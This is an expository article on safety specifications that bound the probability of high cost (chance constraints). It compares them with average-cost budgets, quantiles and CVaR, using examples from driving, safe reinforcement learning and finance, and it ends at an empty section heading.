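# Safety specifications that bound the probability of high cost, and the outcome distributions they allow

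## What does a bound on the probability of high cost say?

A safety specification sets down what a system has to achieve before people rely on it. The simplest kind is a hard limit: the car never comes within two metres of a cyclist. No designer can guarantee that of a machine that works among weather, noisy sensors and other people, least of all when one of its parts is a neural network, whose behaviour engineers know mostly from samples. So designers often limit how frequently things may go badly, and write

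P(C(u) > c) < α.

In this formula, u is what the system ends up doing, and C(u) is its cost, a number that is higher for worse outcomes. The threshold c is the cost above which an outcome counts as a failure, and α is a small probability. The designer chooses c and α.

An automated car, for example, might use a learned predictor to forecast where the nearest road user is heading, a planner to choose a path based on that forecast, and a controller to make the car follow it. The system is all three together, and u is the path the car actually takes. A run is one traffic situation and the few seconds of driving that the software plans for it. A designer who cares only about collisions can define the cost as the negative of the smallest distance between the car and anyone else during those seconds, so that a smaller distance means a higher cost. If the threshold is c = −2 metres, the cost exceeds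 it exactly when that distance falls below two metres. With α = 0.01, this may happen in fewer than one in a hundred runs over the long term.

The cost depends on how the whole car behaves, so the specification is system-level. The formula does not include the predictor's accuracy, and deriving a requirement for the predictor alone is a separate problem.

### Several meanings of "at most c"

Safety specifications use the probability of exceeding a threshold because simply requiring a cost of at most c is ambiguous when the cost varies from run to run. *Engineering Decisions under Risk-Averseness* (Rockafellar and Royset, 2015) gives the example of a structure that may cause at most $100 million in damage over its lifetime. The owner might mean that damage stays within that limit in every conceivable future, on average, or with rare exceptions. Each reading limits a different number calculated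 from the same distribution, so these numbers need separate names.

The distribution function F(t) = P(C ≤ t) gives the probability that a run's cost C is at most t. The exceedance probability, P(C > t) = 1 − F(t), is the probability that the cost is above t. The requirement P(C > c) ≤ α is a tail bound, which people in optimisation and control call a chance constraint. They often subtract the threshold c first and require that C − c be at most zero with probability at least 1 − α. The two forms are equivalent, and the choice between them accounts for much of the difference in notation between papers.

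The expected cost E[C] is the average cost over the distribution of runs. The (1 − α)-quantile, called value at risk in finance, is the smallest value that the cost stays at or below with probability at least 1 − α, or inf{t : F(t) ≥ 1 − α}. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), sometimes called expected shortfall, is the average cost of the worst α fraction of runs.

### Two policies

An invented example shows how these numbers differ. The threshold is c = 25 and the probability bound is α = 0.05. Policy A costs 20 in every episode (one complete run, such as a trip). Policy B costs 0 in 90% of episodes and 100 in the other 10%.

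| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 20 | 10 |
| Exceedance probability, P(C > 25) | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.95-quantile | 20 | 100 |
| Average of the worst 10% of episodes | 20 | 100 |
| Meets P(C > 25) ≤ 0.05 | yes | no |

A passes and B fails, although B's average cost is half of A's. Both would have passed if the designer had read "at most 25" as a limit on the mean. Making B's bad episodes milder doesn't help unless their cost drops to 25 or less. If it dropped from 100 to 26, B's mean would fall to 2.6, but B would still fail because the bound depends only on how many episodes cost more than 25.

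The row with the worst-10% average needs care because two formulas for CVaR are in use, and they give different values for policy B. *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) defines CVaR as the expected cost given that the cost is at or above the quantile, and *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) gives the same expression as the more intuitive way to think of CVaR. Policy B costs 0 with probability exactly 0.9, so its 0.9-quantile is 0. Every episode costs 0 or more, so the condition excludes nothing, and the formula returns the mean over all episodes, 10, instead of the average of the worst tenth.

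The definition in *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information* (2021), a review of the field, avoids the trouble:

CVaR = the minimum over all numbers η of { η + E[max(C − η, 0)] / α }.

For B with α = 0.1 and η = 0, the bracket is 0 + (0.1 × 100) / 0.1 = 100, which is the minimum over η. The two formulas agree when the distribution has no jump at the quantile, which is why the shorter one is so common. But safety costs tend to have jumps, since an event such as a collision either happens or doesn't, so the longer formula is more reliable here.

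CVaR is never smaller than the quantile at the same level. A designer who requires the CVaR to be at most c therefore also gets the tail bound, but the CVaR requirement is usually stricter. Consider a policy that costs 0 in 96% of episodes and 100 in 4%. It meets the tail bound, with an exceedance probability of 0.04. The worst 5% of its episodes consist of the 4% that cost 100 and a further 1% that cost 0. Their average cost is 80, so the policy would fail a CVaR limit of 25.

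### The tail bound as a limit on a quantile

One can write the tail bound without mentioning an exceedance probability at all:

P(C > c) ≤ α holds exactly when the (1 − α)-quantile of the cost is at most c.

Suppose first that P(C > c) ≤ α. Then F(c) ≥ 1 − α. The quantile q is the infimum of the values t with F(t) ≥ 1 − α, so q ≤ c. Conversely, suppose q ≤ c. Distribution functions are continuous from the right, so the infimum is attained and F(q) ≥ 1 − α. Since F never decreases, F(c) ≥ F(q) ≥ 1 − α, and therefore P(C > c) ≤ α.

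In the example, A passes because its 0.95-quantile of 20 is below 25, and B fails because its quantile of 100 is above 25, as before. The quantile is also the lowest threshold at which a policy would still pass. With α fixed at 0.05, A would pass for any c of at least 20, and B for any c of at least 100. An engineer can therefore turn the constraint into a goal by fixing α and looking for the design with the smallest quantile. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) describes this approach and then applies it when the distribution is uncertain, minimising the largest quantile over a set of candidate distributions.

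The formula for the car had a strict < where the tail bound has ≤. The difference matters only when the exceedance probability equals α exactly. For example, a policy that costs 0 in 95% of episodes and 100 in 5% has an exceedance probability of 0.05, so it meets the bound with ≤ and breaks it with <. Its 0.95-quantile is 0, far below the threshold of 25, so a (1 − α)-quantile of at most c does not guarantee the strict bound. The strict bound holds exactly when the quantile at some level higher than 1 − α is at most c. This policy fails that condition because its quantile is 100 at every level above 0.95. In practice, testing cannot distinguish an exceedance probability of 0.05 from one very slightly below it, and ≤ is more convenient because the bound is then equivalent to the (1 − α)-quantile being at most c.

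The other inequality sign, the one inside the probability, deserves more attention. A policy that costs exactly 25 every time never exceeds 25, but it always reaches it. Its P(C > 25) is 0 and its P(C ≥ 25) is 1. With a smoothly varying cost such as a distance, nobody will notice. With a cost that counts things, such as the number of lane departures, a designer has to decide whether hitting the threshold is already a failure. (Some definitions of the quantile also use ≥, including the one in *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization*, inf{u : P(Z ≥ u) ≤ α}. That variant happens to be harmless, as the infimum comes out at the same number.)

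### Why one run settles nothing

A single run that exceeds a hard limit shows that the policy violates it. When a tail bound has α above zero, one run cannot show whether a policy meets the bound, because the bound applies to the distribution of cost across episodes. Policy B has a cost of 0 in nine out of ten episodes but still violates the bound. An episode that costs 100 is a failure, but it may come from the policy that fails in only 4% of episodes and therefore meets the bound. The specification divides all possible cost distributions into those it allows and those it does not.

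A policy's cost distribution depends on the mix of roads, weather and other drivers it meets, so the meaning of the bound depends on that mix too. *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes, Cooper and colleagues, 1972) notes that a chance constraint has as many interpretations as the probability in it, which may, for instance, be total or conditional. Suppose a car exceeds the cost threshold in every foggy episode and in no other, and that 4% of episodes are foggy. Its total exceedance probability is 0.04, so it meets a bound of 0.05, but its exceedance probability given fog is 1. A designer who wants protection in fog has to write a separate bound for fog. If the operator moves the car to a valley where 8% of episodes are foggy, its total exceedance probability rises to 0.08 and it violates the overall bound as well, even though its software is unchanged.

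### Per episode, per hour, per mile

A probability of failure also needs a unit of exposure, such as an hour of operation or a single use. Under the International Electrotechnical Commission's safety integrity levels, as *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) describes them, engineers count failures per hour for parts in continuous operation and failures per use for parts used only occasionally. The same paper cites a British target for nuclear reactors, under which failures that could kill more than 100 people should occur fewer than 10⁻⁷ times per year.

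Leaving out the unit can change a requirement by a large factor. Suppose each episode is a ten-minute trip that fails with probability 0.05. If trips fail independently, an hour of six trips contains at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. Without independence, that probability can range from 5%, if the six trips in an hour always fail or succeed together, to 30%, if no hour ever has more than one failure. To keep the hourly probability to 0.05 under independence, the designer would have to keep each trip's failure probability to about 0.0085.

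The meaning of the threshold c also depends on the unit over which cost is measured. Suppose c is 25 and policy A has a cost of 20 in every episode. If the unit is one episode, A passes. If the unit is a pair of episodes and their costs are summed, A has a cost of 40 every time and always fails. So neither c nor α has a definite meaning until someone defines what counts as one run.

A strict limit on failures per operation can still allow a high failure rate per image. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) considers a learned component that detects a certain sign while an aircraft taxis, and requires the probability of missing the sign to stay under 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. The camera takes many images in one operation, and the paper models them as independent trials, each with the same chance of detection. Suppose that ten images show the sign and that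 one detection is enough (the paper's own confirmation rule is more general). Then a detector that misses the sign in 40% of images would satisfy the requirement, since 0.4¹⁰ is about 10⁻⁴. This calculation depends heavily on independence, however, and glare that spoils one image probably spoils the next one as well.

### α is not the confidence of a test

Testing a system against a tail bound involves two small probabilities that are easy to confuse. The bound α limits how often the system may fail. δ is the maximum probability that the test certifies a system that does not meet the bound, and the test's confidence level is 1 − δ.

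Suppose a team certifies any policy that completes 59 independent episodes without exceeding the threshold. A policy whose true exceedance probability is above 0.05 passes less than 5% of the time, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048. So the test supports α = 0.05 with δ = 0.05. If the team requires 90 clean episodes instead, δ drops to 0.01 and α stays at 0.05. The extra 31 episodes make the certificate more trustworthy, but they don't make a policy that would have passed anyway any safer for its passengers.

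The terminology in the literature is confusing. *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information* refers to value at risk at "confidence level" 1 − ε, where ε plays the role of α, although no statistical test is involved. In *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the confidence level is α itself, which marks the quantile directly, so a strict requirement has an α near 1 instead of near 0. As a result, "α = 0.95" in one paper and "α = 0.05" in another may well describe the same bound.

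### Heating oil and ruin

The idea comes from work in the 1950s on investment and on oil. In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy proposed the safety-first rule, under which an investor names a disaster level of wealth and chooses the portfolio least likely to end below it. Roy's rule has a threshold but no α, because the investor minimizes the probability of disaster instead of keeping it within a limit set in advance.

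The limit came from a scheduling problem. Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958), in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*, planned an oil company's production of heating oil when demand depended on the weather. As Charnes and colleagues later recalled, the team first modelled the task as a game against nature, preparing for the worst possible weather. That seemed wrong because weather is not a malevolent opponent that knows the company's plans. The client, Standard Oil of New Jersey, also had a policy of meeting all demand, but the team found that it had already failed to do so several times, when measures outside the company's control had to close the gap. The policy was therefore impossible to follow literally. The team instead treated a policy as a rule that holds "almost all, but not all, the time", and put a number on "almost". Charnes and Cooper (1959) named the method in *Chance-Constrained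 Programming*.

Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, studied the form in which the two lines meet. An investor maximises expected wealth on the condition that the probability of ending below a survival level s is at most α, the largest probability of ruin that the investor will accept. Count lost wealth as cost and this is a tail bound with an expected cost to minimise beside it. (Arzac, too, calls α a confidence level.)

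He also objected that it contradicts two axioms of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, because with α fixed, no gain in expected wealth, however large, can justify any rise in the probability of ruin beyond α. Someone who accepts those axioms and looks only at the mean and the probability of ruin must behave as if each ruin carried a fixed fine k on top of the money lost. In terms of costs, they minimise E[C] + k · P(C > c). Policy A then scores 20 and policy B scores 10 + 0.1k, so B is better when k is below 100 and A is better when k is above 100, whereas the tail bound rejects B whatever the value of k.

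## Why bound the probability of high cost and not the average?

In reinforcement learning, software learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward for doing its task well. The total reward over an episode is the return. Safe reinforcement learning adds a cost for undesirable behaviour, and most work bounds its average by requiring E[C] ≤ d, where C is the total cost of an episode and d is the budget. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, argue that where risk matters, using the expected cost rarely has much justification beyond mathematical convenience. They ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that her car, on average, does not crash.

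Probably not, but her unease alone doesn't justify a tail bound, and some arguments for one are much stronger than others.

### Cheap episodes can offset expensive ones

A budget on average cost lets a policy offset high-cost episodes with low-cost ones. Policy B has a mean cost of 10, well within a budget of 25, even though a tenth of its episodes cost 100. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls this insensitivity to rare disasters "expectation myopia".

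The same problem arises when training language models to avoid harmful answers. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, studied methods in which a learned model gives each answer a cost C, above zero if the answer is unsafe, and training keeps the average cost at or below zero. If a language model answers two prompts with costs of −10 and 5, the average is −2.5, so the model meets the constraint even though its second answer is unsafe. The team tested this on a model whose average cost was already below zero although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint made it no safer. When they penalised only the positive part of each cost, max(C, 0), safe answers could no longer offset unsafe ones, and the number of unsafe answers fell.

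Negative costs make this case more extreme than most. One answer with a cost of −1,000 can offset 200 answers with a cost of 5. If costs cannot fall below zero, Markov's inequality limits how much offsetting is possible:

P(C > c) ≤ E[C] / c.

Costs are never negative, and each episode with a cost above c adds more than c to the total, so a low average cost limits the fraction of episodes that can exceed c. A designer who wants the probability of exceeding a cost of 25 to be at most 0.05 can therefore keep the average cost at or below 0.05 × 25 = 1.25.

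Designers tend to set the average budget at the level they consider acceptable for a single episode. With a budget of 25 and a threshold of 25, Markov's inequality gives no useful bound on the probability of exceeding the threshold. A policy that costs 26 in 96% of episodes and 0 in the other 4% has a mean of 24.96, so it meets the budget even though it exceeds the threshold in nearly every episode. The tighter budget of 1.25 is too strict, since it rules out policy A, which costs 20 in every episode and never exceeds 25.

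Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, measured how much the tighter budget lowers the return in one case. They simulated a battery on a small electricity network, with a cost for overloaded transmission lines, and allowed the cost to exceed its threshold with probability at most 0.15. Then they replaced this tail bound with the Markov budget, an expected cost of at most 0.15 times the threshold. Using the true model of the network, the best policy under the tail bound had a return of 4.464, and the best mixture of policies under the average budget had 4.455. The average budget excluded some policies that met the tail bound, but this lowered the return by only about 0.2%. The loss could be much larger where good performance requires a steady, moderate cost, as with policy A.

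### A threshold needs fewer prices

To average costs, a designer has to decide how much worse each outcome is than the others. Suppose one car hits something at 10 km/h in 4% of its trips and another hits something at 30 km/h in 1% of its trips. If the cost is the impact speed, their expected costs are 0.4 and 0.3, so the second car is better. If the cost is the square of the speed, which is proportional to the energy of the impact, their expected costs are 4 and 9, so the first car is better.

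A tail bound with its threshold at 5 km/h gives exceedance probabilities of 4% and 1% on either scale. More generally, any rescaling that keeps the outcomes in the same order leaves the exceedance probability as it was, provided the threshold moves along with the scale. The designer has to rank outcomes and draw a line, which is less work than pricing them and leaves less to argue about. (Where to draw the line still matters. At 20 km/h the first car never fails.)

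Majumdar and Pavone avoid arbitrary scales by taking as an axiom that costs are amounts of money. They imagine an agency that lets a robot operate only after its owner deposits enough to cover the damage it may cause. This works less well for injuries, whose price people dispute, than for repairs and fuel. Some designers keep the average but inflate the cost of the worst outcomes until the robot behaves cautiously enough. Majumdar and Pavone call this "cost function hacking" and warn that doing it carelessly can make a robot behave irrationally.

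The argument that a threshold avoids having to decide how much worse one outcome is than another is a good one when the cost measures a single thing, but it has little force when the cost is a composite score. *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) states its safety requirement for a self-driving system as a tail bound and evaluates the system with two costs. One is the negative of the smallest distance to any other road user, which needs no weights. The other is a weighted sum of terms for collision, distance from the goal, sideways drift in the lane, wrong heading and control effort. A threshold on that sum still needs all five weights, because they determine whether a close pass with smooth steering exceeds it.

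### Costs without a usable mean

Some costs have no finite average. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, recall the St. Petersburg lottery, whose payouts can also be treated as costs. An episode then costs 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each of the infinitely many outcomes adds 1 to the expected cost, so the expected cost is infinite. Yet the probability that an episode costs more than 1,000 is only 1/512.

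Statisticians usually describe such heavy tails with a power law. In its simplest form, the Pareto distribution,

P(C > x) = (θ / x)ᵃ for x ≥ θ,

where θ is the smallest possible cost and a is the tail index. A smaller index means a heavier tail, and when a is 1 or less the mean is infinite. The CVaR, being an average over the worst episodes, is then infinite as well. Chen and Wang collect estimates below 1 from several fields, among them 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from nuclear accidents and from cyber incidents, and around 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta.

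With θ = 1 and a = 0.7, the cost exceeds 72 in about 5% of episodes. An engineer who counts these episodes in 10,000 independent runs can estimate their share with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, however heavy the tail. The average of those 10,000 costs depends mostly on the few largest, and collecting more data doesn't help because the average typically grows by a factor of about 2.7 each time the sample becomes ten times larger.

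No real loss is infinite, which is the obvious objection to infinite-mean models. Chen and Wang grant that the world contains a finite amount of money, but defend these models because they often fit the data better. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) concedes that nobody can be sure a real data set comes from such a model, and notes that modellers can cut the tail off or taper it. In the example, however, the mean then depends on the cap. It is about 24 if losses are capped at 1,000, 208 at a million, and 1,670 at a billion. Few data sets include losses large enough to show which cap is right, but the probability of exceeding 72 is 5% under all three.

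Many systems don't have this problem because their costs have a built-in maximum. A simulated robot that runs for 1,000 steps and incurs a cost of at most 1 per step can't exceed a total of 1,000, so its mean cost is finite and fairly easy to estimate. The probability of exceeding a cost threshold can then be harder to estimate than the mean, because the estimate depends on observing enough failures. If that probability is 0.001, estimating it with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100,000 independent episodes. Estimating the mean equally precisely takes only 100 episodes if the cost's standard deviation equals its mean. Chemingui and colleagues give the number of samples needed as a reason not to estimate rare violations directly during training, when the policy also keeps changing.

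### The tail bound is also an average

Anyone who objects to averages as such has to object to the tail bound too. Let h(C) be 1 if the cost exceeds c and 0 otherwise. Then

P(C > c) = E[h(C)],

so the exceedance probability is itself an expected cost, for a cost that is 1 on failure and 0 otherwise. Chemingui and colleagues set up their problem this way. They constrain E[h(C)] and let the designer pick h, which may be a smoothed version of the step or a penalty that climbs steeply as costs approach the danger zone. What a designer really decides is whether to average a graded cost or a yes-or-no one.

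A tail bound therefore still lets acceptable episodes offset failures, but by number rather than by cost. With α = 0.05, a policy may fail once for every 19 acceptable episodes. An episode with a cost of 0 offsets no more than one with a cost of 24, and a failure with a cost of 26 counts as much as one with a cost of 10,000. The car that failed in every foggy episode passed because it had enough acceptable episodes on clear days. Similarly, a language model could answer one kind of dangerous request unsafely every time and still meet a bound of 0.05, as long as such requests make up less than 5% of the prompts.

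Peng and colleagues want to rule this out by requiring a safe cost on every answer, though they admit that finding such a model is "notoriously challenging (if not impossible)". *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), another method for language models, keeps the average on the grounds that enforcing safety on each sample would mean a worst-case constraint over all possible responses, which would probably make optimisation brittle. A tail bound is a compromise between constraining every answer and constraining the average. It permits some failures, but how many it permits doesn't depend on how safe the other answers are.

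### Five algorithms with an average budget

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured the cost tails of policies trained under an average budget. They used three navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robots for research on safe reinforcement learning, to test five standard algorithms that constrain the expected cost. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, each violation at a step adds 1 to the cost, and the budget is an average of 25 per episode. After training, they ran each final policy for 100 episodes, each with a new layout, and averaged the ten highest episode costs to get the CVaR for the worst 10%.

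| Task | Algorithm | Training runs | Return | Mean cost | Average of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
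| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

The worst-10% averages range from 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. But eight of the nine rows also exceed the budget on mean cost, so they don't show that average constraints hide large tails. The algorithms violated the average constraint in those rows, and checking the mean cost would have revealed it.

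Only CPO (constrained policy optimization) on PointGoal1 fits the paper's title, with a mean cost of 19 and a worst-10% average of 139. The worst 10% of episodes contribute 13.9 of the 19, and the other 90% average less than 6. A later comparison in the same paper adds two clearer cases, on the PointPush1 task. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean of 8 and a worst-10% average of 76, and the paper's own method, OQ-SAC, had 20 and 204. In both, practically all the cost came from the worst tenth of episodes. However, all three policies performed their tasks poorly. CPO's return was about a ninth of what the best algorithms reached on PointGoal1, and the two policies on PointPush1 had returns of about zero.

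The study measures CVaR, whereas a tail bound limits the probability of high cost. CPO's figures could come from three episodes in a hundred that cost about 400 each, with the rest at 25 or less, or from almost 30 in a hundred above 25. The first policy would meet a tail bound with α = 0.05, and the second would fail it badly. In one side experiment, with two hazards on the course, 94% of episodes stayed within the budget, so the policy would have met a bound with α = 0.1 on the episodes observed, even though the worst 10% averaged 116.

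Chemingui and colleagues counted the episodes in which CPO kept the cost within a limit of 25. Over the last fifth of training, it did so in 26% of episodes on PointGoal1, 78% on PointCircle1, 26% on CarGoal1 and 58% on CarCircle1. Some of the violations again occurred because CPO missed its average budget, especially on CarGoal1. But even an algorithm that hit the budget exactly would often exceed the limit. Optimisation for reward tends to use up whatever cost the constraint permits, and a policy with a mean cost of 25 and a roughly symmetric cost distribution exceeds 25 in about half of episodes.

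### When a tighter constraint helped

Tetteh and Fleming then tried to bring the tail within the budget without losing the return. On the navigation tasks they tested four families of stricter constraints:

- pursuing reward only in states that a learned model predicts to be safe, and avoiding violations elsewhere
- showing the policy how much of its budget remains, and replacing its reward with a penalty once the budget has run out
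- adjusting the penalty on cost according to the tail of recent episodes
- predicting the whole distribution of future cost at each state and penalising its upper part

With all four, tightening the constraint on PointGoal1 pushed the return towards zero, while the worst-10% average stayed above about 130 and often rose. None of the 17 policies the researchers measured there, including one unconstrained policy, had a worst-10% average within budget. The two families they repeated on PointButton1 ended with returns near zero and worst-10% averages between 200 and 420.

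Results were much better on the locomotion tasks, in which a simulated body runs and each step above a speed limit adds a cost of 1. OQ-SAC, which penalises the predicted tail, kept the tail cost (the average over the worst 10%) at 25 or less in every training run on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, Walker2d, it did so in four of five runs and reached 28.3 in the other. On HalfCheetah it had a tail cost of 0 and a return of 2,868, whereas SAC-Lagrangian with the usual budget on average cost had a tail cost of 597.

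The control experiments suggest that this result didn't depend on constraining the tail. The researchers made a version of OQ-SAC that penalised the mean of the predicted cost instead of its tail, and it was also safe in every run on HalfCheetah and Hopper, the two tasks where they tried it. SAC-Lagrangian also became safe on both tasks after they lowered its average budget during training, to 10 on HalfCheetah and 5 on Hopper, though they tried this with only one training run per setting. Markov's inequality makes this less surprising. When costs can't be negative, a mean of 2.5 guarantees a worst-10% average of at most 25, and here even looser targets worked.

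In these experiments, the task made more difference than the choice between mean and tail. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a policy can control its tail when episodes that are both safe and productive are common. On HalfCheetah, OQ-SAC stayed within budget in all 200 episodes and still ran well. On PointButton1, only 7% of its episodes were safe, though some of those had high returns. The explanation is plausible, but other differences between the tasks could also explain the results, because at least one method controlled the tail in every locomotion task and none did in any navigation task. Tetteh and Fleming also tested the explanation within a single task by varying the number of hazards in PointGoal1, but they used one training run per setting and never found a safe setting.

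The failure on PointGoal1 may also be partly due to the amount of training. Chemingui and colleagues trained for 10 million steps, ten times as long, and their method kept 98.7% of episodes within the limit. Its return in those episodes was 9.8, compared with 19.2 for CPO in the few episodes where it stayed within the limit. So keeping the cost under 25 in nearly all episodes seems possible on that task, at roughly half the return. Their count doesn't show how high the cost was in the other 1.3%, so the result may not contradict Tetteh and Fleming's.

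### What averages do better

The mathematical convenience of averages is worth a lot. A policy's expected cost depends only on how often it visits each state and takes each action there. If ρ(s, a) is the expected number of times per episode that the policy takes action a in state s, and c(s, a) is the cost of doing so, then

E[C] = Σ ρ(s, a) · c(s, a),

with the sum over all states and actions. The expected return has the same form. The numbers ρ(s, a) also have to be consistent with each other, because a policy can leave a state only as often as it starts or arrives there, and these conditions are linear equations. So if the designer knows how likely each action is to lead to each state, finding the best policy within an average budget is a linear program, as Lu and Yi note. Standard software solves very large problems of this type and proves that the answer is optimal.

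A tail bound lacks this structure because visit frequencies do not determine the probability that cost exceeds a threshold. Suppose each step in a hazard has a cost of 1. One robot spends 10 steps there in every episode, and another spends 100 steps there in a random tenth of its episodes and none in the rest. Both have an expected cost of 10 per episode, but the first never exceeds a threshold of 25, while the second exceeds it in 10% of episodes.

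Lu and Yi recover some of the structure by adding the remaining budget to the state. The probability of exceeding the budget from any point can then be computed from the probabilities one step later. This makes the problem larger, since rounding the budget to 100 levels gives about 100 times as many states. Their main guarantee also assumes a planner that can solve this larger problem, and they don't claim that a fast one exists. They do show that learning under a tail bound needn't take many more samples than learning under an average one, so the difficulty is mainly computational.

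Averages also reflect severity. Making policy B's bad episodes milder lowered its mean but left its exceedance probability unchanged. Majumdar and Pavone conclude that tail bounds suit yes-or-no events such as collisions but are a poor fit for outcomes that cover a range. They accept expected cost where the distribution is known to have no long tail. Repair bills for a large fleet are an example. If the bills are independent and have no heavy tail, the total for a million trips will be close to a million times the mean, and the operator has to budget for that total. The share of bills above some threshold would be much less useful for budgeting.

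Designers can use both a tail bound and an average. Deglurkar and colleagues put a tail bound on their driving system and, in the same paper, measure its robustness with an average, though they add that other statistics would also work. They find the set of disturbances to the system's input, such as sensor errors, under which the expected cost stays below a limit. The larger that set is, the more robust they consider the system. Arzac's investor combined the two in a single problem. A robot designer can do the same by minimising expected cost among the policies that meet the tail bound, so that a failure costing 26 counts as better than one costing 100.

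## Which cost distributions does the bound allow?

A tail bound constrains a cost distribution at a single point. Since P(C > c) = 1 − F(c), its allowed set is

{P : P(C > c) ≤ α} = {P : F(c) ≥ 1 − α}.

On a graph of the distribution function F against cost, a distribution belongs to the set if its curve has a height of at least 1 − α at cost c. With c = 25 and α = 0.05, the height at a cost of 25 must be at least 0.95. The bound does not restrict the curve's shape below that cost or how slowly it rises to 1 above it.

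The allowed distributions are also exactly the mixtures in which each episode's cost is drawn with probability 0.95 from a distribution whose costs never exceed 25, and with probability 0.05 from a distribution with no restrictions. Any such mixture meets the bound because only the second distribution can produce a cost above 25. Every allowed distribution can be split this way because at least 95% of its probability lies at or below 25. The first distribution comes from 95% of the total probability, taken from that part, and the second comes from the remaining 5%.

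The bound allows the unrestricted part to have an infinite mean, which makes the mean of the whole distribution infinite. The St. Petersburg lottery, which has an infinite mean, narrowly fails with c = 25 because its cost exceeds 25 in 6.25% of episodes. It passes with c = 32, even without dilution, because its cost exceeds 32 in only 3.1% of episodes.

### Changes that keep a distribution in the set

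Raising c or α enlarges the set. If c′ ≥ c and α′ ≥ α, then P(C > c′) ≤ P(C > c) ≤ α ≤ α′, so whatever met the old bound meets the new one. Raising one and lowering the other usually gives two sets that overlap without either containing the other. A constant cost of 50 breaks the bound with c = 25 and α = 0.05 but meets the one with c = 200 and α = 0.01. A cost of 1,000 in 4% of episodes and 0 in the rest does the opposite. (A designer can impose both bounds.)

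Lowering costs also keeps a distribution in the set. The cost can rise in some episodes, as long as the new distribution function is at least as high as the old one at every cost. Economists call this ordering first-order stochastic dominance. Kou and Peng (2014), in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*, treat a similar condition as the minimum requirement for any reasonable risk measure, and both the quantile and CVaR satisfy it.

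If engineers keep revising a design, and the cost distributions of successive versions converge to a limit, then the limit meets the bound whenever every version does. Convergence in distribution means that Fₙ(t) approaches F(t) at every t where F has no jump. For any such t above c, Fₙ(t) ≥ Fₙ(c) ≥ 1 − α for every version, so F(t) ≥ 1 − α. Letting t fall towards c gives F(c) ≥ 1 − α, because distribution functions are continuous from the right. *Risk Measures on P(R) and Value At Risk with Probability/Loss function* (Frittelli, Maggis and Peri, 2012) proves this for a wider family of sets of distributions, which can restrict the distribution function at every cost and not only at c.

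Closure under limits depends on the inequality signs. With < in place of ≤, a series of policies that fail in 4%, 4.9%, 4.99% of episodes and so on would all pass, but their limit, which fails in exactly 5%, would not. Even with ≤, small errors in cost can matter. If a policy that always costs 25 instead always costs 25.01, its exceedance probability rises from 0 to 1. A simulation can therefore get the cost distribution almost exactly right and still wrongly pass or fail a policy if a lot of the probability is near the threshold.

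### Requirements that lead to a tail bound

Financial regulators face a similar sorting problem when they decide which firms hold enough capital. He and Peng (2017), in *Surplus-Invariant, Law-Invariant, and Conic Acceptance Sets*, started from properties that such a test ought to have and asked which tests have them. A firm defaults when its capital position falls below zero, so with c − C as the position, default corresponds to a cost above the threshold. Their requirements then become:

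- Only the overshoot max(C − c, 0) matters, so costs far below the threshold earn no credit.
- The verdict depends only on the distribution of cost.
- Multiplying every distance from the threshold by the same positive number leaves the verdict unchanged.
- A distribution passes if every version of it with the extremes cut off passes.

He and Peng prove that any test with these properties is a tail bound for some α, apart from small differences in borderline cases. They also prove that under a stronger scaling requirement, where the multiplier may vary from episode to episode, the only possible tests are P(C > c) < α and P(C > c) ≤ α. This makes sense because such a multiplier can change the size of an overshoot but can't create or remove one.

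The first requirement suits safety well, because a very smooth trip shouldn't make up for a worse one elsewhere. A limit on CVaR violates this requirement. For example, a policy might cost 30 in 4% of episodes and 0 in the rest. Its worst 5% of episodes average (4 × 30 + 1 × 0) / 5 = 24, within a limit of 25. If the other episodes cost 25 instead of 0, the average becomes 29 and the policy fails, although the overshoots are the same.

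The scaling requirement is much harder to accept. It implies that doubling every overshoot can't turn a pass into a fail, and many designers would want it to. They could instead limit the average overshoot, E[max(C − c, 0)] ≤ d. This meets the other three requirements but not the scaling one, since doubling the overshoots doubles their average. So the theorem shows that a designer who accepts the other three requirements but rejects the tail bound must also reject the scaling requirement, but it doesn't show that a tail bound is the right test.

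### Mixing two allowed distributions

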